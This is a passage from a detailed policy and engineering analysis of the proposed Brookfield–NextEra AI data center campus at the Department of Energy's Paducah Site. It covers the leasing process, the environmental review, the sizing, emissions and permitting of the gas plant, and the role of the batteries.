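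The two projects would take about 32,600 cylinders from the department, but most of the uranium in them would still be waste. If a company starts with material containing 0.3% uranium-235, raises part of it to the natural level of 0.711%, and leaves the rest at 0.2%, it can sell (0.3 − 0.2) ÷ (0.711 − 0.2), or about 20%, of the uranium. The other 80% would still need storage or conversion. Federal law requires the department to accept such waste from licensed enrichment companies for disposal, at the companies' expense.

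### The department's case for doing both at once

The Department of Energy argues that reuse and cleanup support each other. Cleanup frees land for new industry, and companies can use material that the department would otherwise have to treat as waste. The department can also share services such as security and emergency management with its tenants. In *Energy Department Turns Liabilities Into Assets*, its announcement of the General Matter lease, the department said that the old plant's workforce and infrastructure were helping to attract private money.

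The argument for building during the cleanup is strongest for land away from the old plant. Much of the Paducah Site was never part of the factory, and leaving open fields empty until 2070 would not clean the groundwater. Separate roads, clear rules for digging and a ban on new wells would prevent many conflicts between builders and cleanup crews.

Timing is a bigger problem. The department intends to propose its main cleanup decisions by 2029, including final cleanup levels for the whole site "based on anticipated future use." The first part of the campus could open in 2028. By then, Brookfield's lease would have largely settled the future use of 785 acres, before the public could comment on the cleanup levels. Industrial land usually needs less cleanup than land for homes, so this could save the department money, but it would also make a stricter cleanup less likely. If the department later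 needed to drill or dig on the leased land, it would have to work around a running data center. General Matter's lease offers little evidence so far about how well construction and cleanup can be done together, because the company has permission only to prepare its site.

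## How the Department of Energy offered the land and chose the developers

The Department of Energy made the Paducah announcement almost 16 months after its first call for ideas. It listed 16 possible sites in April 2025, narrowed the list to four in July, invited offers for Paducah that autumn, and named Brookfield and NextEra in July 2026. The two companies won only the chance to negotiate, and no signed lease had become public by early December 2026.

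### From 16 sites to four

On April 7, 2025, the department published a request for information, which is a nonbinding open call for comments. According to the Paducah Citizens Advisory Board, officials had picked 16 federal properties where developers could build data centers quickly, partly because existing energy infrastructure might speed up permits for new power plants, including nuclear ones. They wanted the first data centers running by the end of 2027. The Paducah American Energy Hub fact sheet gives 2028 as the earliest start for the Paducah campus.

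Besides supporting data centers, the advisory board, a group of residents that advises the department on the cleanup, urged it to make enough utilities available for new industry. The board also asked the department to look for ways to speed up the cleanup, to reduce federal liabilities and free more land. More than 20 community organizations endorsed the supporting letter. But the letter dates from May 2025, over a year before the partners published the campus's size or power source. It shows local support for AI at the site in general, but is weak evidence of support for a 1.8 GW campus with a gas plant.

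On July 24, 2025, the department chose four sites to take forward. World Nuclear News' *Data centres and energy proposals sought for Savannah River* lists them as Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Savannah River in South Carolina, and Paducah. Each site then ran its own competition to choose developers. The Idaho laboratory offered 44,000 acres, according to the law firm Perkins Coie, and Paducah could hardly match that much land. Its main attractions were its power lines and its location on the river.

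### What the Request for Offers asked for

The Request for Offers is dated October 31, 2025, and the department announced it on November 4. Companies had until January 30, 2026, to respond. The department held an industry day and toured the site with companies on December 18, which left them six weeks to finish their offers. That was a short time to plan a project of this size, and it favored companies that already had money, partners and a standard design.

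The U.S. Department of Energy offered 785 acres, about 22% of the Paducah Site, but the boundary was not firm. Barber reported in November 2025 that the department had only "tentatively identified" the parcel, and the department's own slides listed up to 700 acres as available. The department also invited offers for "all or a portion" of the property, so a bidder could have asked for much less.

Companies could propose a data center with its own power supply, a data center and power plant built in phases, or a power project alone. The department encouraged nuclear and geothermal energy and promised favorable consideration to anyone who combined a data center with a new nuclear plant. Its slides described three phases of development that would include advanced nuclear power. But the department chose a gas plant and hasn't explained why. A new reactor would have been hard to fit into a schedule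 that starts in 2028, and a proposal could score well without one.

According to an online summary of the Department of Energy's files, evaluators gave equal weight to four criteria:

- the project's chances of success
- the bidder's experience and capabilities
- budget and financing
- regulatory compliance and siting

None of these headings covers the rent a bidder would pay, so the department apparently cared more about finding a developer that could complete the project than about getting the best price for the land.

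The U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025) states that applicants alone would fund the projects and would have to build, operate and eventually decommission them. The department offered to sell them services at the site but offered no subsidy. Because it was renting out land rather than buying anything, the usual federal purchasing rules didn't apply.

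Bidders also had to secure interconnection agreements, the contracts under which a grid owner lets a new plant or large customer connect. These agreements normally follow technical studies that can take years, so few bidders could have had one by January. The department told bidders that the site lies outside any utility's certified territory. In Kentucky, a retail supplier normally has the exclusive right to serve customers in its territory, so this suggests that no utility had an automatic right to supply the campus.

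Some bidders may have expected the existing lines to carry far more power than they can. Perkins Coie wrote that the site could support up to 3 GW of energy production, which matches the capacity of the disused switchyards.

Ownership rules may matter for Brookfield. Bidders had to be US-organized companies with majority domestic ownership, and the department checked them for foreign connections in a security review separate from the technical review. After signing, a tenant would need written consent before transferring its rights to a company under foreign influence. Brookfield began as a Canadian company and manages money for investors worldwide. Neither July release identifies the legal entity that would sign the lease, and large developers often set up a separate company for each project.

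### What the selection gave the companies

The U.S. Department of Energy announced its choice on July 29, 2026, six months after the deadline. It didn't name any other bidders in its announcement, say how many there were, or publish scores. It also left unclear whether Brookfield and NextEra had bid together or the department had paired them.

An official cleared the lease of the full 785 acres on May 4, well before the announcement, in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Categorical Exclusion Determination Form* (2026). By then the department had evidently decided to offer the whole parcel, and it may already have known who would get it.

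Selection allows a company to negotiate a lease with the department. In the joint release, NextEra Energy (2026) and its partners wrote only that the department had selected Brookfield "to lease land". The U.S. Department of Energy (2025) also treated selection and negotiation as separate stages at Oak Ridge, where its solicitation has a chapter on negotiations after the one on evaluation. Until it signs a lease, Brookfield has no right to occupy the land or build on it. Either party can presumably still withdraw.

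Some of the coverage leaves unclear whether the companies have signed a lease. Tamborrino reported that the companies said they had "signed a partnership", but a partnership between companies is not a lease of federal land. On August 4 the U.S. Department of Energy described the development as sitting on "leased land", without mentioning a signature or a date. By contrast, the department's *Site Characterization and Environmental Monitoring (Parcel A)* (2025) states explicitly that it "has executed a lease agreement" with the uranium company General Matter.

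### What the lease would settle

The department's power to lease comes from the Hall Amendment, a 1993 law that lets it help the local economy by renting out land it doesn't currently need at facilities it is closing or reconfiguring. The initial term can't exceed 10 years, but the lease can include an option to renew for longer if the energy secretary finds that this serves national security or the public interest. The department may charge less than the market rent and may accept services, such as maintaining the property, as part of the payment.

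The rent and length of the campus lease are not public. The rent probably matters little to Brookfield. Even at $10,000 an acre per year, a made-up figure far above farmland rents, 785 acres would cost $7.85 million a year, or less than 0.01% of the $100 billion investment.

The length of the lease matters much more. A lender will not want to finance buildings meant to last decades if the tenant could lose the land after ten years. The department might handle this as it did in its solicitation for the Idaho laboratory. Mondaq's *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* describes 6 to 18 months for development, one to two years for construction and at least 10 years of operation, with renewals "considered upon formal review". Brookfield would want something firmer, such as a right to renew on terms agreed in advance.

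If Brookfield signed at the start of 2027 and each stage took as long as in the Idaho timetable, the first part of the Paducah campus would open between mid-2028 and mid-2030. A 2028 opening is therefore possible, but only if nearly everything goes as fast as the department thinks it can.

General Matter's lease is the best guide to the other terms, since it covers land on the same site under the same law. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Transmittal of the Leasing Data Package for Leasing Parcel A* (2025) summarizes the lease's main conditions for regulators. General Matter may use the land only for industry, may not pump groundwater as a supply, and must confirm in writing every year that it is complying. The department keeps the right to enter and clean up the land, but it has to coordinate with the company and must not "materially disrupt" its operations. If Brookfield's lease has the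 same clause, it would protect Brookfield well, because a data center runs day and night and almost any digging near its power cables could count as disruption. It would also make it harder for the department to do more cleanup there.

When its lease ends, General Matter must remove what it built on the surface and restore the ground, including planting a seed mix that provides nectar for pollinators, unless the department approves another use. The Request for Offers likewise made applicants responsible for decommissioning. Decommissioning a campus of this size would be a large job, and the tenant might have left or gone bankrupt by then. A carefully written lease would require Brookfield to set money aside in advance or a parent company to guarantee the work.

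Liability is harder to settle because contamination could come from a wartime munitions factory as well as the uranium plant. The Kentucky Ordnance Works made TNT at the site from December 1942 to August 1945. The department's data package for General Matter places the TNT process areas west of the uranium plant, on the same side as the 785 acres, so the parcel could include part of the old factory. If builders found explosives or TNT residue there, the lease would have to make clear who paid for the removal and the delay.

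The department's cleanup agreement with its regulators also requires 90 days' notice before a sale or transfer. At General Matter's site, the department gave notice in March 2025, well before the lease. EPA reviews a package of environmental data before a lease. For the 785 acres, that package would show how much of the land lies over contaminated groundwater and where the old TNT works stood, so the public would probably learn more about the land from it than from anything published with the announcement.

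### How 785 acres fits with 600

The department drew the 785-acre parcel in 2025, before it had a developer or a design, and cleared all of it for leasing. The 600 acres in the fact sheet are the area the partners later allotted to the data center alone. If the data center is inside the parcel, 185 acres remain for roads, substations, open space, or some of the power equipment.

The 200-acre gas plant would almost fit in the remainder. The fact sheet's figures appear to be rounded, so the 600 and 200 acres might actually total 785, which would leave no room for the 300 acres of batteries. This reading is consistent with the department's statement in August that "the development" would sit on about 785 acres. But the joint release describes only Brookfield as leasing federal land, and the department has placed the gas plant and batteries "at or near" the campus. It is safer to assume that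 Brookfield would rent the whole parcel and that the sites for NextEra's equipment have not been settled.

The U.S. Department of Energy also intends to lease a 188-acre parcel, which its *Lease of Real Property (Leasing Parcel C)* (2026) cleared on April 29, five days before the 785-acre parcel was cleared. The smaller parcel is about the size the gas plant needs, but the department didn't name a tenant, and the land appears to be on the opposite side of the site. Even together, the parcels total 973 acres, 127 fewer than the fact sheet allots to the whole project. At least some of the power equipment would therefore have to stand on other land, unless the partners shrink its footprint.

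### Whether the project will get a full environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to consider environmental effects before they act. For a project with significant effects, an agency prepares an environmental impact statement, which compares alternatives in detail. If it isn't sure whether the effects are significant, it can start with a shorter environmental assessment. A categorical exclusion, like the one for the lease, means the agency doesn't have to prepare either document.

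The review of the lease is therefore already over. The form from May 4 describes the lease in a few lines and doesn't mention a data center. But the exclusion is questionable even for a lease, because it applies only if the reasonably foreseeable use of the land would not significantly change its environmental impacts. By May the department had had the bids for more than three months, and it was leasing the land specifically for data centers. A very large data center on what is now mostly open land would clearly change the impacts.

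The official who signed the form also certified that the department had not "segmented" the proposal, which means splitting a large project into small pieces so that each one looks harmless. Segmentation is the most likely ground for a legal challenge. The department could answer that the lease is a separate decision and that it will review construction once it has a design.

The U.S. Department of Energy has handled environmental review of General Matter's land step by step. It excluded the lease from further review in July 2025, according to its *Lease of Real Property (Leasing Parcel A)* (2025), and then excluded site surveys in August. In October it excluded tree clearing on about 70 acres, according to its *Site Preparation Including Tree Clearing (Parcel A)* (2025). The lease provides a safeguard by requiring General Matter to go through the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own environmental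 review as part of its licensing.

A data center needs no nuclear license, so the campus would lack that safeguard. Another federal agency could still trigger a review. For example, the Army Corps of Engineers might have to permit work in wetlands or the river, and the Tennessee Valley Authority might have to approve a connection to its grid. But each agency could limit its review to the small part of the project it oversees. If the gas plant stood on private land, the state would issue most of its permits, and the federal review might barely cover the plant.

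The department has one older study to draw on, its *Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant Draft Environmental Assessment* (2015), which considered transferring land at the site to new owners or tenants. The department later cited the final version in support of General Matter's lease. The assessment covers industrial use in general and came out a decade before the Request for Offers, so it can't replace a study of this project's water, noise and air pollution.

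Byron Gary of the Kentucky Resources Council has some grounds for his worry about skipped permits. The documents so far show how the department could stay within the rules by using one exclusion after another, without ever studying the whole project. They don't show it breaking the law. The department is also under political pressure to move quickly. It issued the Request for Offers partly to carry out an executive order called *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*.

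NextEra Energy Resources (2026) promised in its question sheet, and again on the project's website, that the gas plant and data center would undergo "rigorous review" under local, state and federal requirements. The promise appears in an answer about water and applies to what must happen before regulators approve any withdrawal. It commits the companies only to what the law already requires. To answer Gary's concern, the department would have to commit to a single environmental impact statement for the campus, the gas plant, the batteries and the new power lines.

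### Portsmouth and Savannah River

Paducah is one of several former weapons sites where the department wants data centers. The closest match is Portsmouth, in Ohio, which is also a former gaseous diffusion plant with a long cleanup ahead. The department announced a project there in March 2026, four months before Paducah's, although Portsmouth wasn't on the July 2025 shortlist of four sites. The department said that Paducah builds on the "partnership model" it announced at Portsmouth. The Associated Press, in its report in the West Kentucky Star, called the two projects similar but gave no developer, size or fuel for Portsmouth.

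In July 2026, the department chose the engineering contractor Amentum to develop an AI data center and a power plant at Savannah River, where the government once made tritium and plutonium for nuclear weapons. The Associated Press didn't identify the plant's fuel in its report. Perkins Coie wrote that the department expected to lease 250 to 450 acres at the site, between a third and a little over half the size of the Paducah parcel. Amentum would probably need outside investors because it earns its money from engineering and services, whereas Brookfield's main business is investing.

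The Savannah River project seems to be at about the same legal stage as Paducah. The department picked Amentum "to negotiate a lease", according to the Associated Press, and Brookfield is in the same position. The projects differ mostly in how they were presented. At Paducah, the energy secretary came to the site and announced a $100 billion investment before the department had announced a signed lease.

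## The gas-fired power plant

NextEra hasn't chosen a site for the campus's gas plant or disclosed what type of plant it would build or which pipeline would supply it. By early December 2026, no turbine order, permit application or grid connection request for the plant had become public. NextEra expects the plant to start in 2032 at the earliest.

### What is known about the plant

The U.S. Department of Energy describes the plant as "grid-connected". The plant would feed the regional grid, which would supply the campus, so the campus could keep running when the plant was down if the grid had power to spare. Some developers instead plan to supply nearby users directly, with no connection to the main grid. Marcellus Drilling News' *Bluegrass Power Plans $3B Gas-Fired Plant in Fayette County, OH* describes an 800-megawatt plant of this kind.

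At 2 GW, the plant would be the largest gas plant in Kentucky, slightly larger than TVA's Paradise site, which has about 1.8 GW of gas-fired capacity from a combined-cycle plant and some newer turbines next to it. Kentucky's largest utilities asked in 2025 to build two gas units of 645 MW each, according to WUOT (2025), a public radio station in Tennessee. The Paducah plant would have about the capacity of three such units.

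The project may include more than one gas-fired plant. Niemeyer (2026), in *Hyperscale data center, natural gas-fired project planned for Paducah's former nuclear plant*, wrote of "power plants". NextEra also used a plural in a letter of May 8, 2026, attached to the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *Staff Opinion 2026-002* (2026), saying it expected "natural gas resources" to form the "backbone" of its supply for data centers. Splitting the plant up would make it easier to find land, but each site would need its own pipeline and power line.

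NextEra is much more likely to build a combined-cycle plant than to use simple gas turbines, which are less efficient. The campus would need power around the clock, which suits a combined-cycle plant. In its question sheet, the Paducah American Energy Hub also mentions water to cool the generating units, and simple turbines need very little cooling water. NextEra has favored combined-cycle plants elsewhere, including a 1,450 MW plant it was considering for a data center in North Dakota, according to Utility Dive (2025).

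### How a combined-cycle plant works

In a simple gas turbine, a compressor forces air into a chamber where the gas burns. The hot exhaust expands through a turbine, which spins a generator and drives the compressor. The exhaust leaves at around 600°C, and a simple plant wastes that heat.

A combined-cycle plant instead sends the exhaust through a boiler, where it turns water into steam that drives a second turbine. A condenser cools the steam back into water, and a pump returns the water to the boiler. If the fuel contains 100 units of energy, the gas turbine turns about 35 into electricity and the steam turbine adds about 18, for a total of 53. But a combined-cycle plant is more expensive than a simple turbine, takes longer to build and starts up more slowly, so utilities tend to keep simple turbines for the few hundred hours a year when demand peaks.

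The table compares the two types at 2 GW, assuming that the plant produces 85% of its maximum output over the year and that gas costs $4 per million British thermal units (Btu). The combined-cycle plant is assumed to burn 6.4 million Btu of gas per megawatt-hour, which is typical for a new one, and simple turbines 9.5 million.

| | Combined cycle | Simple turbines |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 53% | 36% |
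| Gas burned per day at full output | 0.30 billion cubic feet | 0.44 billion cubic feet |
| Electricity per year | 14.9 terawatt-hours | 14.9 terawatt-hours |
| Carbon dioxide per year | 5.1 million tonnes | 7.5 million tonnes |
| Fuel cost per year | $380 million | $565 million |

At full output, the 2,000 MW combined-cycle plant would burn about 307 billion Btu of gas a day, assuming it uses 6.4 million Btu per megawatt-hour. That is about 296 million cubic feet of gas, at 1,037 Btu per cubic foot. At an 85% capacity factor, the plant would generate about 14.9 million megawatt-hours a year. Burning a million Btu of gas releases about 53 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so the plant would emit about 5 million metric tons a year.

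Simple-cycle turbines would cost about $185 million a year more to fuel than a combined-cycle plant, which is a strong reason to expect a combined-cycle design. That design would still burn about 92 billion cubic feet of gas a year, roughly a quarter of Kentucky's current use.

### What it would add to Kentucky's emissions

Kentucky's power plants emit roughly 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, based on recent data from the U.S. Energy Information Administration, and most of that comes from coal. The new plant would increase those emissions by about a tenth. It would also generate more than a fifth as much electricity as the state does now, so its emissions per megawatt-hour would be less than half the state average.

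Nearly all of the plant's 5 million tonnes would add to Kentucky's current emissions, because the campus is a new customer and the plant wouldn't replace coal plants. Only surplus power could displace coal. Even if 0.2 GW did so in every hour of the year, coal plants would emit only about 1.8 million tonnes less. If Brookfield didn't build in Paducah, it might well build the same data center in another state, in which case the effect on global emissions would depend on how that state generated its power.

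The 5 million tonnes also exclude leaked methane, the main component of natural gas and a powerful greenhouse gas. Each 1% of the gas that leaked between the well and the plant would add the equivalent of about half a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, based on warming over a century.

None of the partners has mentioned capturing the plant's carbon dioxide. A 2024 federal rule required new gas plants that run this much to capture 90% of their carbon dioxide starting in 2032, but the Trump administration has moved to repeal it.

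### Whether there would be surplus power

The Paducah American Energy Hub's website promises the grid more dispatchable capacity (power that operators can call on when needed) than the data center would use. The gas plant's capacity would exceed the campus's full load by 0.2 GW, and outages and maintenance would use up that whole margin.

A plant of this size would probably consist of several blocks, each with a gas turbine and its share of steam power. An industry report carried by Megaproject describes a plant in Pennsylvania where seven large GE Vernova turbines would support up to 4.5 GW, or about 640 MW each. Three such blocks would produce 1.93 GW, so the surplus might be only 0.13 GW even at full rated capacity.

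A more generous assumption is that NextEra builds three blocks totaling exactly 2 GW. If each is off for three weeks a year for planned maintenance and broken down for 5% of the remaining time, it is available for 49/52 × 0.95, or about 89.5%, of the year, and the plant can supply 1.79 GW on average. A campus running at its maximum would use slightly more than that, leaving no surplus over a full year.

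With one block off, the plant could supply only 1.33 GW, and the campus would need another 0.47 GW from elsewhere. If NextEra serviced the blocks one at a time, the campus would have this shortfall for a total of at least nine weeks a year. NextEra would presumably do this work in spring and autumn, when the grid usually has power to spare, but breakdowns could happen at any time of year.

The plant could still have a surplus, because data centers seldom draw their maximum all year. If the campus averaged 80% of its maximum, or 1.44 GW, the plant could send an average of about 0.35 GW to other customers. That would be useful locally, but it is only about 0.3% of the MISO grid's peak demand of around 120 GW, so it would do little to lower prices across the region.

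MISO also requires suppliers to hold more capacity than their customers' peak demand, and to allow for breakdowns, it credits a plant with less than its full size. With a reserve of 8%, close to MISO's requirement for summer 2025, a 1.8 GW campus needs 1.94 GW of credited capacity. If MISO credited the gas plant with 95% of its size, it would count for 1.9 GW, slightly less than the campus needs. The winter requirement is higher. Batteries could make up the difference, and in its May letter NextEra argued that a battery would help the data center meet its capacity obligations. With the campus at full load, the gas plant alone would probably not create the surplus that the Paducah American Energy Hub claims for it in the fact sheet.

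### Turbines

Large gas turbines are scarce. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make nearly all of them, and in December 2025 GE Vernova said it had sold out through 2028 and had little left for 2029. Turbines usually have to arrive about two years before a plant opens, so NextEra would need delivery in about 2030. It must already have a place in the queue or get one soon.

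NextEra is better placed than most buyers to get turbines because it announced an agreement with GE Vernova in January 2025 to develop gas plants together. But it hasn't publicly assigned any turbines to Paducah, and it needs many for other projects. Energy Connects' *Trump Approves NextEra Gas Expansion to Meet Rising Power Demand* (2026) describes plans for up to 10 GW of gas plants in Texas and Pennsylvania, which the United States and Japan would own jointly. The North Dakota proposal and a 750 MW plant in Louisiana bring the total to about 12 GW, or roughly 19 turbines of the size planned in Pennsylvania. NextEra already has definitive agreements for hubs in Texas and Pennsylvania, so those projects would probably get turbines first if there weren't enough for all of them.

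The partners haven't published a price for the Paducah plant, but similar projects give a rough idea:

- NextEra's proposed 3.75 GW plant in Fayette County, Pennsylvania, would cost $13 billion, according to the Herald-Standard's *NextEra holds open house for $13B Fayette County power plant proposal* (2026). That is about $3,470 per kilowatt.
- The 800-megawatt plant in Ohio would cost $2.5 billion to $3 billion, or $3,125 to $3,750 per kilowatt.
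- The Kentucky utilities expected to pay nearly $3 billion for their two units and for keeping two coal plants open longer, so the gas units would cost less than about $2,330 per kilowatt.

The two Kentucky units may be cheaper because the utilities planned them earlier, before prices had risen as far, and could build at existing power stations. The Pennsylvania and Ohio prices are the better guide for a new site. At those prices, a 2 GW plant at Paducah would cost about $6.3 billion to $7.5 billion. That is a small part of the $100 billion, so a higher turbine price would be unlikely to stop the project, though a late delivery could do more damage.

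### The gas supply

The plant would need a pipeline that can deliver 0.3 billion cubic feet of gas a day, and the partners haven't named one. The trade publication Marcellus Drilling News noted in *NextEra to Build 2 GW of New Gas Plants to Power $100B* (2026) that Kentucky's pipelines run toward Appalachia, which produces much of the country's gas. The gas could just as plausibly come from the Gulf Coast, since the Texas Gas Transmission and Trunkline systems both cross western Kentucky.

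Even with a pipeline nearby, NextEra would need a firm contract, which reserves space in the pipe every day of the year. Cheaper contracts let the pipeline company cut off deliveries when the line is full, often in the coldest weather. If no firm space were left, the company would have to add compressors or pipe, and federal regulators would have to approve any large expansion.

Even a firm contract can't prevent every supply failure. During a severe winter storm in December 2022, pressure fell on the Texas Gas Transmission line that supplied gas plants owned by Louisville Gas & Electric and Kentucky Utilities. The plants lost output, and the utilities had to cut off some customers. At Paducah, a similar failure could shut down all the blocks at once if they shared a pipeline. Some gas plants store fuel oil for such emergencies, but NextEra hasn't said whether this one would.

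NextEra has experience buying gas. In December 2025 it agreed to acquire Symmetry Energy Solutions, a large gas supplier, according to Nuclear News' *NextEra expands data center plans* (2025). That could help it find gas at a good price, but it would still need a pipeline connection. No pipeline route or supply contract for Paducah is public.

### The air permit and the siting certificate

NextEra would need an air permit from the Kentucky Division for Air Quality before it could start building. Burning gas produces nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. With modern controls, a combined-cycle plant emits about 0.0074 pounds of them per million Btu. At 85% use, the plant would emit about 350 tons a year, well above the 100 tons at which federal law requires a full review of a new plant like this. NextEra would have to install the best available pollution controls and show through computer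 modeling that the air would still meet federal standards.

The permit review typically takes a year or more once the application is complete. NextEra can't complete an application until it chooses a site and a turbine model, because the modeling depends on both. So the lack of a public application is unsurprising, but a delay in choosing the site would also delay the permit.

The second state approval depends on who owns the plant. A regulated utility has to show the PSC that its customers need a new plant. The Kentucky utilities sought certificates of public convenience and necessity, as well as site compatibility certificates, for their two 645 MW units (Kentucky Public Service Commission, 2025). NextEra isn't a Kentucky utility, so its plant would presumably count as a merchant plant, which sells power at prices the PSC doesn't set. Merchant plants need a construction certificate from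 a separate state siting board. The board considers matters such as noise, traffic, property values and the effect on the grid, but not whether Kentucky customers need the power.

Kentucky law normally requires the exhaust stack of a merchant plant to be at least 1,000 feet from neighboring property and 2,000 feet from schools, hospitals and homes in residential neighborhoods. This helps explain why NextEra wants 200 acres for a plant that would cover much less. If the site were square, each side would be about 2,950 feet long, and the stacks would have to stand in the middle 21 acres. The stacks might not fit on a long, narrow site unless the board granted an exception or local rules set a different distance.

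According to the Paducah American Energy Hub's question sheet, the gas plant would make noise during normal operation, which could further limit the choice of land.

The siting board has to decide within 120 days of receiving a complete application, or 180 if it holds a hearing, so the certificate is unlikely to cause the longest delay. According to the Kentucky Public Service Commission, the board conditionally approved a merchant gas plant of about 75 MW in Madisonville, also in western Kentucky, in April 2025 and approved its final site plan that June. Construction can take much longer than approval. Sebree Solar II's *Notice of Operations* (2026) shows that a 150 MW solar farm in Henderson County started operating nearly three years after the board's order, and a large gas plant is harder to build. NextEra would therefore need its certificate by about 2028. If it built on federal land,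 lawyers might also have to settle how far the board's authority extends there.

### The grid connection

The gas plant needs an interconnection agreement too, and the studies for it would show which grid upgrades NextEra would have to pay for. MISO would conduct the studies if the plant connected to Big Rivers' lines, and TVA would if it connected to TVA's. The Department of Energy hasn't specified which grid it means by "grid-connected".

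MISO has a temporary fast track for urgently needed power plants. It ends on August 31, 2027, according to the American Public Power Association, and can take no more than 68 projects. By September 2026 it had accepted 58, leaving ten places. In the association's list of projects in the September round, NextEra's only Kentucky entry is a 155 MW battery called Tradewater. The company did enter its 750 MW gas plant in Louisiana. According to the *ERAS Informational Guide* (2025), MISO publishes every fast-track request and the name of the company behind it, so any request from NextEra would be public.

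NextEra could still apply for the gas plant, but it would be relying on a grace period from the beginning. As S&P Global reported when MISO proposed the rules, a project must plan to start within three years of applying and can then get a grace period of up to three more. A company that applied in August 2027 would have to give a start date no later than August 2030, well before NextEra expects the plant to be ready. The grace period could extend that to August 2033. MISO's guide also requires applicants to control their site, and NextEra hasn't settled on one for the gas plant.

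Studies in the slower, standard process take three years or longer, according to Modo Energy. If NextEra applied at the start of 2027, it could expect a connection agreement in 2030 at the earliest. To open the plant in 2032, it would have to pay for turbines and probably start building before it knew what the connection would cost.

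## The batteries and the years before the gas plant runs

According to the Paducah American Energy Hub fact sheet, the data center and the batteries could start as early as 2028 and the gas plant as early as 2032. The campus could therefore run for about four years before the plan's only new source of electricity starts. But in the joint release, NextEra Energy and its partners promised to add generation in stages, "ensuring the data center's growing power needs are met by new supply." If "supply" means electricity, they can't keep that promise before 2032 unless NextEra builds something it hasn't announced.

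The partners haven't published the stages, so outsiders can't tell how large the campus would be in 2028 or 2030. Arnold (2026), writing for Kentucky's electric cooperatives, also says the data center and batteries would come first, with generation following as the campus grows. A Brookfield spokesperson told WKMS that the "first components" of the data center could come online in 2028, which suggests a small start.

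### How much the batteries could hold

Nearly all new grid batteries are racks of lithium-ion cells in steel containers. Power electronics turn the grid's alternating current into direct current to charge the cells, then reverse the process to discharge them. Each conversion wastes some energy, and so does cooling the containers. A typical installation returns about 85% of the electricity it takes in.

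How long the batteries could sustain 2.6 GW depends on how many cells NextEra installs, and the company hasn't published that number. The table shows what three common durations would mean.

| Duration at 2.6 GW | Energy delivered | Time it could carry the full 1.8 GW campus | Energy needed to recharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 5.2 GWh | 2.9 hours | 6.1 GWh |
| 4 hours | 10.4 GWh | 5.8 hours | 12.2 GWh |
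| 8 hours | 20.8 GWh | 11.6 hours | 24.5 GWh |

The best guess is that the batteries can run at full output for four hours, mainly because MISO rates a battery on the output it can sustain for that long. The 300 acres set aside for them could hold either a four-hour installation, at about 35 megawatt-hours per acre, or an eight-hour one, at about 69, and developers have built sites at both densities. NextEra also gave no duration when it announced 168 MW of batteries in a deal with Meta, according to Energy-Storage.news' *NextEra signs 2.5GW of renewable energy agreements with Meta* (2025).

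### Why 4.6 GW of "generation" misleads

The trade press repeated the companies' combined figure for the gas plant and the batteries. *Brookfield, NextEra to Develop $100B Data Center Campus at DOE's Paducah Site* (Patel, 2026) included "4.6 GW of Dedicated Generation" in its headline.

With fully charged four-hour batteries, the project could put out 4.6 GW for four hours. Output would then fall to the gas plant's 2 GW, and the batteries would need 12.2 GWh to recharge. With the campus at full load, the gas plant would have only 0.2 GW to spare, so recharging the batteries from it would take 61 hours, or about two and a half days. Otherwise, they would have to charge from other power plants on the grid.

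Power plants with 4.6 GW of capacity could generate 110 GWh in 24 hours, but the Paducah gas plant could generate only 48 GWh, of which the campus would use 43. Each cycle of the batteries would lose nearly 2 GWh. The batteries would therefore add a lot of power for a few hours but slightly reduce the total electricity available.

### What the batteries would be good for

The batteries could still help avoid straining the grid when local consumption peaks, a use the Paducah American Energy Hub fact sheet mentions. On a hot evening, four-hour batteries could power the whole campus for four hours and still send 0.8 GW to other customers. They would recharge overnight, when demand is lower and power is usually cheaper. Winter is harder because demand often peaks in the morning and again in the evening. Powering the full campus through two four-hour peaks would take 14.4 GWh, so the batteries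 would have to partly recharge in between.

AI training creates a different problem because it can make a large data center's power draw swing by hundreds of megawatts within seconds. Thousands of processors calculate in step, pause to exchange results, and start again. If the 1.2 GW of computing equipment at Paducah cut its use by 30% during each pause, the swing would be 360 MW, and covering ten seconds of it would take only 1 megawatt-hour. Batteries suit this job because they can change their output in a fraction of a second, while a gas turbine responds more slowly and wears out faster if it has to follow such swings. But the batteries need to be close to the campus, and NextEra hasn't chosen sites for them. Even with batteries nearby, Brookfield may well need smaller devices inside the buildings.

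Batteries can also help during grid faults. Data centers tend to switch to their own backup power when the grid's voltage dips. In July 2024, a line fault in northern Virginia caused about 60 of them to disconnect at once, which left the grid with about 1.5 GW more generation than it needed. If the Paducah campus disconnected at full load, it could cause a larger surplus by itself. Nearby batteries could absorb the surplus by charging, or hold the voltage steady enough that the campus stayed connected.

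The batteries couldn't replace a power plant during a long outage. With one of three gas blocks off for maintenance, the campus would be 0.47 GW short at full load. Batteries that last four hours at full power could cover that shortfall for about 22 hours, but the maintenance might take three weeks.

NextEra also can't get all these benefits at once. A battery that has just discharged through an evening peak can't help during a fault at 10 p.m., and one kept full for emergencies can't earn money by storing cheap night-time power. The partners haven't said whether Brookfield, NextEra or the grid operator would control the batteries and so decide which use comes first.

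### Capacity on paper

MISO treats energy, the electricity itself, separately from capacity, which is a commitment to be available when the grid needs it. If Big Rivers doesn't hold enough capacity to meet MISO's reserve requirement, it can buy the rest in MISO's auction. The auction takes place each spring and sets a separate price for each season of the year beginning in June.

Batteries also count as capacity. Four-hour batteries would cover the full campus's summer requirement of about 1.94 GW if MISO credited them with at least 75% of their 2.6 GW. The reserve was about 18% in winter 2025–26, compared with 8% in summer, which would raise the requirement to 2.13 GW and the credit needed to 82%. Two-hour batteries would be rated at only 1.3 GW before MISO applied its credit, well below either requirement.

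NextEra might be able to cover the whole campus's capacity requirement years before the gas plant runs. That may be what the companies mean by "new supply", and in that narrow sense they could keep their promise. The main uncertainty is how MISO will rate batteries. From June 2028, it plans to credit each type of resource according to how well it performs in the hours when the grid is closest to running short. Batteries perform well if those shortages are brief. As more batteries join the grid, the remaining risk shifts to longer shortages, and each new battery is likely to earn less credit.

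### Where the electricity would come from until 2032

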